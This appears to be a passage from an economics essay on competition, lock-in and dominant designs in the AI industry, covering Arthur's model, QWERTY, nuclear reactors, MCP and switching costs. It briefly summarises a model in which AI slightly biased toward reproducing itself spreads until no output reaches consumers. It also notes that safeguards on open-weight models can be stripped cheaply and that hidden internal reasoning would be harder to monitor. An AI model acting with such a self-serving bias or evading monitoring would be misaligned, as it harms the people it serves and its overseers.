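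Some of the productivity gap comes from better workers and from the higher prices a plant can charge when it has few competitors nearby, rather than from inefficiency. These differences are included because productivity in these studies is whatever output the measured inputs don't explain. But Syverson argues that the large differences persist under other methods of measurement. A 10% increase in a lab's costs from a safeguard would be small compared with a productivity ratio of nearly 2 to 1.

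More productive plants are still more likely to survive in almost every country and period that economists have studied. Less productive plants last because the best ones can't serve the whole market, either because their costs rise as they expand or because some customers want a slightly different product. AI labs face similar limits. Moonshot paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

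Customers' tastes matter too. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps can use hundreds of models. Developers adopted better models within weeks, and popular apps used several at once, so switching looked easy. Yet developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens (pieces of words), compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and in its ordinary mode scored 60% on a coding test, compared with Gemini's 73%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test missed, a stronger brand or a better fit with coding tools. The comparison is rough, because Google had only just released Gemini 2.5 Pro and at first limited how much developers could use it. OpenRouter's customers are also not typical, since many write software or chat with fictional characters.

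### What makes selection tight

Competition removes a design choice quickly when the choice is expensive, buyers can see its effects and switch easily, many independent rivals offer alternatives, and people use the product often enough to notice the difference.

The concrete industry shows the effect of letting customers switch suppliers easily. Ready-mixed concrete is much the same everywhere but very expensive to transport, so builders can choose only among nearby plants. Syverson found that where plants are close together, the least productive ones are more productive than the least productive ones elsewhere, and the gap between the best and worst plants is smaller. AI has no such transport costs, but large American suppliers keep customers in other ways, which Taboga says include bundling AI with other software, holding customers' data and having contracts that customers trust.

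*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI software decides how much of a firm's output goes to consumers and how much goes into building more machines that run the same software. If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, machines biased towards building more of their own kind sell for less and die out. If buyers have only an imperfect signal, however accurate, software with a slight bias spreads, because as the bias gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in reproduction. These small biases accumulate until all output goes into building machines and none goes to consumers.

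That ending depends on AI that reproduces through production and on nobody intervening. The result about small biases is more widely useful because it explains how competition could remove large faults but leave small ones. Competition can also remove a safeguard that fully informed buyers would have paid for, if buyers notice its drawbacks but not its benefits. For example, if a safety check adds ten seconds to every answer, users notice the wait but not the accidents the check prevents.

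The number of rivals matters because buyers choose whole products. A bank choosing among hundreds of suppliers could find one with both the coding ability it needs and the rules it prefers for refusing requests, but if there are only four, it will probably take the best coding model and accept its rules. A safeguard can then spread because the lab that uses it is good at something else, or disappear because that lab fell behind for unrelated reasons.

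How often a flaw appears has the largest effect on how quickly competition removes it. Suppose each user has 1,000 conversations a year with an assistant, and half of the users who encounter a certain flaw leave. If the flaw appears in one conversation in a thousand, a user encounters it about once a year, which puts the product at a disadvantage of roughly 0.5 per year. Its market share would fall from 50% to 5% in about six years. If the flaw appears in one conversation in a million, the disadvantage is 0.0005 per year, and the same fall would take about 5,900 years.

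Airlines that own their regional partners pay higher wages than those that hire independent partners, but they have fewer delays and cancellations, chiefly in bad weather. Storms are common enough for an airline to learn whether the extra cost is worthwhile. AI developers can't learn in the same way from constitutional crises, which are far too rare. A single disaster can drive away customers who never experienced the flaw, but only after the harm has happened.

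### Similarity among rivals as a test

Nobody can observe *s* directly for most features, but comparing rivals may give a rough indication. If labs with different owners and ideas all make the same choice, competition has probably fixed it. If they choose differently and all keep growing, the choice looks open. For instance, leading models still differ in how readily they guess rather than decline to answer.

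Similarity among surviving firms can mislead, because the imitation Alchian described makes them alike whether or not they have found the best method. Economists face the same difficulty with neighbouring plants, which may have similar productivity because they learned from each other or because they faced the same conditions. Syverson describes a partial remedy, which is to check whether firms closer in location, technology or products resemble each other more. Copying is the likelier explanation if labs that hire each other's staff make the same choice and distant labs selling to the same customers don't.

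Current differences between AI products can mislead because the market is young. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. A feature that started with half of the market then and had a disadvantage of 0.2 a year would still have 31% today. That could easily be mistaken for lasting variety, although the feature's share would be heading for 5% by 2037. But a feature's current share also limits how strong the pressure against it can have been. If the feature still has 40% after four years, its average disadvantage was only about 0.1 a year, and at that rate it would take 29 years to fall from half of the market to 5%.

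## How can an early choice of technology become hard to reverse?

In the calculations so far, a costly feature had the same disadvantage every year. But with increasing returns to adoption, each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, so a design's disadvantage can grow as its rival spreads. A property of AI that starts out open could become fixed this way.

### Why popular technologies improve

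One source of increasing returns is learning. Engineers discover a machine's faults through use and correct them in later versions. According to the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), supersonic aircraft improved quickly once designers had experience from real flights. Another source is scale. A railway has to lay its track whether it carries one train a day or fifty, so its cost per ton falls as freight grows. In Arthur's example, road and rail start with similar costs, until a new industrial region happens to send its goods by rail. Rail becomes cheaper, which attracts customers from the roads and makes it cheaper still.

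Users also benefit from compatibility. On an island with no traffic rules, the safest side of the road is the one that other drivers use. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a gauge that the economic historian Douglas Puffert traces to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with the tramways there and kept their gauge for his railways. Most engineers have since favoured a wider gauge, but a new line must match its neighbours' gauge for trains to run between them.

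Durable investment makes an early choice last. A firm that has already paid for its equipment will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running something better. By itself, this only delays a change until the equipment wears out. None of the railway equipment from Stephenson's time is still in use, but the gauge is, because railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, and any new track or trains have to fit what is already there.

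Some technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites become scarce. For such technologies, an early lead tends to fade, and competing technologies share the market.

### Arthur's model

The best-known version of Arthur's model, published in 1989, has two technologies, A and B, and an endless line of buyers. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

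A technology's value to a buyer depends on the buyer's own taste and on how many people have already adopted it. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a buyer who prefers B values it at *b* and values A at a smaller amount, *a*. Each adopter of a technology then adds *r* to its value, so A is worth *a* + *rn*(A) to this buyer and B is worth *b* + *rn*(B), where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted each technology. The buyer will choose A anyway if A's lead, *n*(A) − *n*(B), is greater than (*b* − *a*)/*r*. In the same way, a buyer who prefers A will choose B if B is far enough ahead.

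Suppose every buyer values their favourite of two technologies at 119 points and the other at 100, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. Buyers will choose their less preferred technology only if it leads by at least 10 adopters, because that lead is worth 20 points and their preference is worth 19. Once either technology is 10 ahead, every later buyer chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

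Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to move A's lead up or down by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, calculates A's chances with the mathematics of a gambler who plays until either winning a target sum or going broke. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that A eventually wins when its lead is *x*. Because the two moves are equally likely, *P*(*x*) is the average of *P*(*x* + 1) and *P*(*x* − 1). It must therefore follow a straight line from 0 at a lead of −10 to 1 at a lead of 10, which gives *P*(*x*) = (*x* + 10)/20.

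If neither technology starts ahead, A wins half the time, and lock-in comes after 100 buyers on average. If A starts with a lead of four sales, it wins 70% of the time. Four early sales can therefore have a large effect on a market that later has millions of customers.

Now suppose A is the safer design and only 45% of buyers naturally prefer it. The formula becomes *P*(*x*) = (1 − *k*^(*x*+10))/(1 − *k*^20), where *k* is 55/45, the ratio of B's natural supporters to A's.

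| Buyers who naturally prefer A | A's lead at the start | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 4 | 70% |
| 45% | 0 | 12% |
| 45% | 4 | 29% |
| 45% | 7 | 54% |

A small majority of buyers gives B a large advantage. A lead of 4 more than doubles the safer design's chance of winning, but the safer design needs a lead of 7 to become the favourite.

Luck matters more when lock-in happens quickly. If lock-in required a lead of 20, the safer design would win from a level start only 2% of the time, because B's larger number of natural supporters would have more time to take effect. If it required a lead of 5, the safer design would win 27% of the time.

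The cost of changing the outcome rises as one technology pulls ahead. When A and B are level, a payment of 20 points persuades a buyer who prefers B to choose A. Once B is ahead by 50, its popularity is worth an extra 100 points, and even a buyer who prefers A needs more than 81 points to choose it. Arthur concludes that small subsidies fail after lock-in, while a large enough one can drive out the dominant technology. A government that knows which technology it wants should favor it from the start, but governments often don't know, and trying out many undeveloped technologies is expensive too.

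Lock-in is certain in this model only because the returns never stop rising. If people eventually have nothing more to learn about either technology, both may survive. Buyers in the model also can't wait for a technology to improve, and they ignore what later buyers might do. Nobody owns either technology, so no supplier cuts its price to gain an early lead. Arthur made these assumptions to keep the analysis simple, and his critics focused on them.

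### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal typebars struck the paper from below and tended to jam when hit in quick succession. Typists could not see the printing point, so they might notice a jam only after printing a string of identical letters. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. They moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from a single row (David 1985, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*).

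At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival manufacturers soon found other ways to prevent jams, and some sold a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which are enough to write over 70% of English words.

David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted from the start to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers changed the machines to suit typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

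David argued that the industry had settled on the "wrong system". As evidence, he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, its efficiency gains repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disagreed in *The Fable of the Keys*, finding "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. A 1956 test by the US General Services Administration failed to confirm the Navy's result, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak's keyboard an advantage of 2 to 6% at most.

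QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that lock-in causes large losses, but the typing tests don't refute David's account of how it won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that rival manufacturers could have offered typing lessons with their machines, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. QWERTY may have won largely through an accident of timing and still be almost as good as the alternatives.

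Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory experiment in defense of QWERTY. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product over time, and found no case in which people did. This is evidence against the idea that increasing returns usually trap people, but it is weaker evidence about typists, who had spent far longer learning a keyboard than anyone spends in a laboratory.

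### Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes

Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. For example, someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people choose or keep an inferior technology even though a better one is known and a feasible arrangement could bring about the better outcome, with benefits greater than its costs.

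Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree path dependence is rare because someone could usually make money by preventing it. They discuss an example of Arthur's in which all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to each of the first ten buyers and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten adoptions. Buyers who compare only current values always choose A, although a hundred buyers would get a total of 1,750 from B and 1,450 from A.

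An owner of B could solve this by paying early buyers. The owner could win them over, on Arthur's figures, by paying slightly more than 6 to each of the first ten and slightly more than 3 to each of the next ten, or just over 90 in total. After those twenty sales B would be worth as much as A, and after ten more it would be worth more, so the owner could recover the money by charging later buyers. If A had an owner who also offered discounts, B's owner could still afford to spend more, because B eventually creates more value.

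The history of video recorders shows that an early lead does not always lock in a technology. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975, two years before the American company RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format. Sony's lead had some value because people could exchange tapes only if they had the same format. But RCA's machine could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. Buyers could easily see the benefit of fitting a whole football game on one tape, and the companies behind VHS expected to profit from offering the longer recording time.

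The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to a better keyboard, if one existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected that this kind of argument is circular. It assumes that a market can't have failed, because if it had, someone would have profited by fixing it. David also replied that the most profitable choice for one firm, given the situation it has inherited, may not be best for society. For example, an employer that retrains its typists loses the benefit when they move to another firm. He also asked why he should have to prove that the losses from lock-in are large when his critics had not shown that they are small.

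Inefficiency was a secondary concern for David. His *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) defines a path-dependent process as one that can't shake free of its history, whether or not the result is inefficient. Puffert adds that the cases cited by David and others typically involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, which would usually make the cases second-degree path dependence. This narrows the disagreement with Liebowitz and Margolis, who have good reason to expect suppliers to correct many errors that buyers can see. But a second-degree mistake can still leave users worse off, and people choosing between new technologies often have little evidence about how each will perform later.

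### When the harm falls on outsiders

Liebowitz and Margolis expect people who know they would benefit from a better technology to pay for the change. Buyers of video recorders did this when they bought machines with a longer recording time. The argument is much weaker when a technology harms people outside the market.

In the example with lock-in at a lead of 10, suppose that B is ahead by 15 and that each sale of B does 50 points of harm to strangers. The next buyer gains 49 points by choosing B if they naturally prefer B, and 11 points if they prefer A. Either way, the sale harms strangers more than it benefits the buyer, but the buyer still chooses B. The owner of A could pay the buyer to switch but could not recover the cost from the strangers, because they are not customers.

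The strangers could in principle pay buyers to choose A, but they may be too numerous to organise, and each may be waiting for the others to pay. They may not know what is harming them, and some may not yet be born. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that if a remedy costs more than it is worth, the mistake was unavoidable. But a government may be able to protect the strangers more cheaply than they could protect themselves, for example by making sellers liable for the harm. If the benefits of such a law would exceed its cost, failing to pass it leaves what Liebowitz and Margolis define as a third-degree mistake.

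Buyers may ignore harm to others even without increasing returns, but increasing returns add a reason to act early. If A and B start level, charging buyers of B for the 50 points of harm would lead everyone to choose A. Once B is ahead by 50, the same charge would change nobody's choice, because even buyers who prefer A gain 81 points by choosing B. By then, forcing them to switch might do more harm than good. So society can end up with a technology that it should have avoided but that is no longer worth replacing.

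### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how one early customer can influence a whole industry. Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this design became dominant largely because the US Navy had developed it for submarines.

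Light water reactors had strong rivals in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International. Governments wanted plutonium for weapons, and gas-cooled and heavy water reactors suited this purpose because operators could refuel them without shutting them down. (Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen.) The military then turned its attention to propulsion. The US Navy compared a type of light water reactor with one cooled by liquid sodium. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the programme, strongly favoured water, and the sodium-cooled reactor on the submarine USS *Seawolf* proved less reliable.

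In Cowan's account, light-water reactors had a large head start when utilities began buying, and they were entrenched by the time rival designs were ready. Even France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water around 1970. Experience helped operators run their reactors for more of the year. Regulators also developed their rules while light water was spreading. Lindberg thinks these rules are now a formidable barrier to other designs, especially in countries that follow the detailed approach of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

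The evidence that light-water reactors are inferior is less clear. Lindberg mainly objects that they use fuel inefficiently and create waste that is hard to manage. Current rules classify 96% of the content of spent fuel as waste, although other kinds of reactor could use it. But Lindberg also reports that new uranium discoveries made recycling less urgent, and saving fuel matters less when uranium is plentiful.

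Some engineers, including Rickover, had practical reasons to prefer light water. He considered sodium-cooled reactors expensive to build, complex to operate and slow to repair. In a 1953 memo he warned that reactors that look simple and cheap on paper turn out to be complicated, expensive and behind schedule when built. Britain's gas-cooled Dungeness B station supports the warning. It was ordered in 1965 but did not produce electricity until 1983.

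No one knows how good the other reactors would be today if engineers had worked on them as much as on light-water reactors. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same problem about electric cars, which might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries. The reactor case is therefore good evidence that an early lead can decide which technology dominates, but weaker evidence that the market chose the wrong one.

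The Navy had a sensible reason for its choice, since Rickover needed an engine for submarines. Utilities later adopted the same technology. David calls a decision like this a historical accident because the people making it had reasons unrelated to its later importance. An early AI customer with unusual needs, such as an army, could influence later products in the same way.

Lindberg cites three possible ways out of lock-in from later work by Cowan and Staffan Hultén: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market in which a rival can develop. Even after nuclear accidents, neither governments nor utilities pushed for a different reactor design. Lindberg expects that a collapse of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear power than lead to a different design. A niche such as heating factories or dealing with nuclear waste might work better,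 because developers could gain experience with a new kind of reactor there before it had to compete to supply electricity.

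## Has AI settled on a dominant design or common standards?

The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors had such a large effect because utilities had not yet settled on a reactor type. A choice about AI can have a similar effect only on parts of the technology that firms have not yet settled.

### How one design takes over

In 1978 the management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback described a pattern in manufacturing. When a product is new, nobody knows exactly what customers want from it, so firms try many designs. Eventually most of them adopt the same architecture, called the dominant design. According to Murmann and Frenken's (2006) review of later research, a central idea is that firms then put less effort into new products and more into better ways of making them.

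In 1900 American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol cars. Ford launched the petrol-driven Model T in 1908, added a moving assembly line in 1913, and by the mid-1920s had cut the price from about $850 to less than $300. But Ford's machinery had become so specialised for making one design efficiently that changing to a new model in 1927 was expensive and stopped production for about six months.

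A dominant design can also lose its place. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) describes a cycle in which a breakthrough starts a period of competition between many designs. One wins, and firms improve it in small steps until another breakthrough restarts the competition. Anderson and Tushman expected this competition to last longer when the breakthrough makes firms' existing skills obsolete. In the cement, glass and minicomputer industries, they found that the original version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design.

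Under one definition, a design is dominant only if it takes more than half of new sales and keeps that share for at least four years, so people can identify it only in retrospect. For example, someone counting cars in 1900 would probably have predicted that steam would become the dominant design.

### How firms win a standards battle

*The Art of Standards Wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) studies how firms win contests between products that can't work together. A large installed base (the customers who already use a technology) helps, because new customers want to be compatible with existing ones. People also avoid a technology they expect to lose, so firms can gain by signing up well-known allies early, even before the product is ready. A firm that has fallen behind can offer an adapter, which lets its customers work with the leading technology.

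American railways are an example of all of these. In the 1860s they used several gauges. Just over half of the track had Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, while most Southern lines used 5 feet. Congress then chose the narrower gauge for the transcontinental railway, so everyone could see that it was likely to win. Southern companies kept their track for another twenty years by using adapters, such as hoists that lifted a carriage onto different wheels. In 1886 they agreed to change together, and over about two days crews moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track.

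The change itself was quick, although it took months of preparation. So even a standard with a large installed base can change if its users coordinate.

### Transformers and their hybrids

Almost all large language models are based on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, compares each token in a text with every earlier one. This takes about *n*²/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons each time the model applies attention.

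The transformer is a dominant design by Anderson and Tushman's measure, but its parts are changing. In *LLMs are complicated now*, Barber (2026) recalls that Meta's Llama models in 2022 and 2023 were stacks of identical transformer blocks. Newer models mix several kinds of attention and send each token through only some of their parts. Barber attributes a similar change in recommendation systems to the need to make them more capable while keeping them cheap to run.

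Many of the new designs are hybrids. Most of their layers use a kind of attention that takes less computation. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. The summary can lose details, so the remaining layers use a fuller form of attention. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, as essentially a scaled-up version of the company's earlier experimental hybrid. Two months later, *Why do Kimi and DeepSeek appear in the same model architecture diagram?* (Li, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3-Flash used Kimi's design in 34 of its 45 layers and also borrowed from DeepSeek. Copying between rivals may therefore produce a common hybrid within a few years. The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, because the leading American labs publish little about how they build their best models.

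Murmann and Frenken recommend treating a product as a system of parts, because firms can agree on the core while still experimenting with the rest. This approach suits language models well. The models also partly fit Abernathy and Utterback's prediction that innovation shifts from product to process, since hybrids mainly make a familiar product cheaper to run. But models are still gaining new abilities quickly, so that shift is far from complete.

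A lab that changes architecture has to rewrite low-level software and usually train a new model. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) covers several methods that reduce this work by turning an existing transformer into a hybrid without retraining it from scratch. Customers hardly notice the change, because they still send and receive text.

Architecture matters for safety because it affects what people can inspect. Today's models do much of their longer reasoning in text that people or other programs can read. A design that did more of this reasoning in its internal state could be cheaper but harder to monitor, and buyers would notice only the difference in price.

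### A common training sequence

Developers have converged on broadly the same training method. They first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results. They still differ over which examples to use and which behaviour to reward.

The first stage costs much more than changing the later ones. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot instead of creating its own, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, found that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

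A developer's choices about behaviour are therefore easy to undo once the weights are public. But most companies that download a model have no reason to pay even a few thousand dollars to change behaviour that doesn't bother them. A disposition that customers never notice could pass from one base model into many products, even though no one chose it as a standard.

### Protocols for connecting agents to tools

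An AI agent needs access to other software, such as a calendar or a customer database. Without a shared protocol, connecting ten AI applications to the same hundred tools takes 1,000 separate connectors. A shared protocol reduces this to 110 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the project's leaders, reports that MCP's software development kits were downloaded more than 90 million times in November 2025 and more than 700 million times in the thirty days to 23 November 2026. Downloads overstate use, because automated systems may fetch the same package many times. Data from OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, are better evidence. By August 2026, ChatGPT users' agents were calling tools through MCP 98 times as often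 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, while Anthropic still controlled the protocol. That December, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. This reduced the risk to rivals that Anthropic would change the protocol to suit its own products. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by October 2026, including the Chinese company Ant Group and the US government's standards institute.

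Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol people most often compare with MCP, lets one agent find another and hand it a task, while MCP connects an agent to a tool. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists more than 150 organisations as supporters, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. Supporting a standard requires very little of a company, so a long list of supporters is weak evidence that the standard has become dominant.

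MCP is clearly the leading standard for connecting AI applications to tools, but at two years old it is too young to pass Anderson and Tushman's four-year test. It is also still changing. The July 2026 version removed the opening exchange that set up a lasting session between an application and a tool, so that any available server could handle any request. Developers had to adapt their software. The maintainers must now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*).

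For safety, the most important unsettled part is identity. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to book a trip, and the assistant passes the task to a travel agent program, which charges the company's card. If the payment system sees only the travel program's credentials, it can't check whether the employee had permission to spend the money. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) argues that agreement on MCP and A2A has left this problem unsolved. MCP's maintainers seem to agree that work remains, since *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) made agent identity and security a priority in August.

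A requirement to pass on the user's identity would be much easier to add now than after companies have built thousands more systems without it. It would also avoid much of the competitive problem in the earlier example of labs A and B, because both labs would be following the same specification. But the foundation can't force anyone to implement the secure parts of a protocol, and an agent that proves whom it works for can still do something harmful.

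### Published rules for behaviour

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. Anthropic published a long new version of a similar document, Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Both set out whose instructions a model should follow when the company, a business customer and a user disagree. Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its reasons and on the model's own judgement than OpenAI does.

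Anyone may copy either document, but neither has become a standard, partly because labs gain little from sharing one. If OpenAI adopted Claude's constitution, Claude would not become more useful to its customers the way MCP becomes more useful with each new tool. Businesses that use several models might like them to behave alike, but they can usually get most of what they need by writing their own instructions.

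Even there, the agreement is only about format. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts AGENTS.md, which its *Projects* page describes as a simple format for guiding coding agents. It gives companies a common place to put instructions for an agent, but each company writes its own. A shared format for behaviour documents could help in a similar way, because outsiders could ask every model the same questions and compare the results with what its developer promised.

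To change a behaviour document, a lab has to train its model again and check for side effects, but it does not need a new base model. Its customers then have to test their products again. This takes little enough work that labs can keep revising their documents, so this layer is still open. It also matters a great deal for safety, because it covers situations too rare for buyers to have a view on.

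### What it costs to change models

Many suppliers accept requests in the same form, so a program can often switch models with a few changed lines of code. For example, the food delivery company DoorDash sends simple code reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. In DoorDash's own tests, this pair did better than the Anthropic models it had been using and cost less. The start-up Lindy moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's V4 and reported saving millions of dollars, according to *Western giants quietly switch to Chinese AI models*, on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026).

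The strongest apparent evidence on the other side comes from the House investigation of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reported a warning that removing the models once they were entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the committ, chairmen used those figures for earlier foreign technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They see the same pattern emerging in AI, but wrote that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

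DoorDash's answers to the committees support the shorter estimate. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It expected replacing one model embedded in a larger system to take six months, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has a reason to understate the difficulty of switching away from Chinese models because it is under investigation for using them, while the chairmen have a reason to exaggerate it because they want Washington to support American alternatives.

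A whole country could still realistically need years, because someone has to find the models first. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product it sells. Customers learned that Composer 2 came from a Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make the search much easier.

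Switching costs weaken whatever demand there is for safer models, especially where companies have built AI deepest into their systems. In a hypothetical example, a company pays $100,000 a month for an embedded model and could get an equally good one for $40,000. Replacing it would take three engineers six months at $20,000 each per month, or $360,000 in total, which the savings would repay within six months of the switch. If the second model cost the same as the first but was safer for third parties, the company would have no savings to offset the $360,000. If switching took only an afternoon, a small preference for safety might be enough to make the company switch.

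### What could reopen the contest

| Layer | Position in late 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Settled core, with attention still varying | A design that is much cheaper or can do something transformers can't |
| Training | Settled sequence, open choice of behaviour to reward | A way for models to keep learning while in use |
| Tool protocols | MCP leads, with identity rules still open | Agents that write their own connectors cheaply |
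| Behaviour documents | Open | Already open, though a shared test could make them more alike |

Hybrids are unlikely to reopen the whole contest over architecture, because they build on skills that transformer engineers already have and labs can convert some of their existing models. A model that kept learning from each customer would be a larger change. A month after release, it might behave differently than it did in the developer's tests, and two customers who bought the same model would end up with different ones. Published rules and safety tests are both designed for models that stay much the same between releases.

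Better coding agents could weaken lock-in at the other layers. A shared protocol saves a lot of work when people have to write 1,000 connectors, but much less if an agent can write each one in a minute. Agents could also do much of the six months' work of replacing an embedded model. Barber is wary of expecting agents to handle the low-level software for increasingly complicated models, because someone still needs a reliable baseline to check their output against. A bank that replaces the model behind its loan decisions has the same problem. An agent might rewrite the code in a day, but the bank would still have to find out whether the new model turns down the wrong people.

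## Does competition fix how capable AI becomes?

Labs that use the same architecture and training sequence still compete over how good their models are. That competition could fix the general level of capability AI reaches, when it gets there, or the mix of abilities, such as whether models are better at programming than at teaching.

### Why a lab can't stand still

A lab that stopped improving its models would soon have to cut its prices. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If prices follow that trend, rivals will do a job the lab charges $100 for today for about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two years. To match them and keep its revenue steady, the lab would have to sell 13 times as much each year as the year before.

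Its bills would not shrink to match. The $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company is in effect betting that it will sell much more AI than it does now, which would be hard to do with today's models.

If one lab gave up its computing capacity, a rival would probably take it. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

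Leaders of the labs also believe they have no choice. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, directs its research towards AI that improves AI because he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not claiming that greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice. Lab A in the earlier example was in the same position.

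### How close the rivals are

In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026). Within about three months, the Gemini 4 models had put Google back among the leaders. A company with Google's money and chips can evidently recover from a bad year, so when one such company falls behind, the competitive pressure on the others eases only briefly.

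Training a strong model also takes less computing than outsiders assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each. On chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, which many large companies could afford. A lab would also have to pay for the experiments needed to learn how to use those operations well, and for running the finished model for customers.

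Followers benefit from better methods too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing could match today's leading model in about fifteen months, if it learned the same methods. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the frontier.

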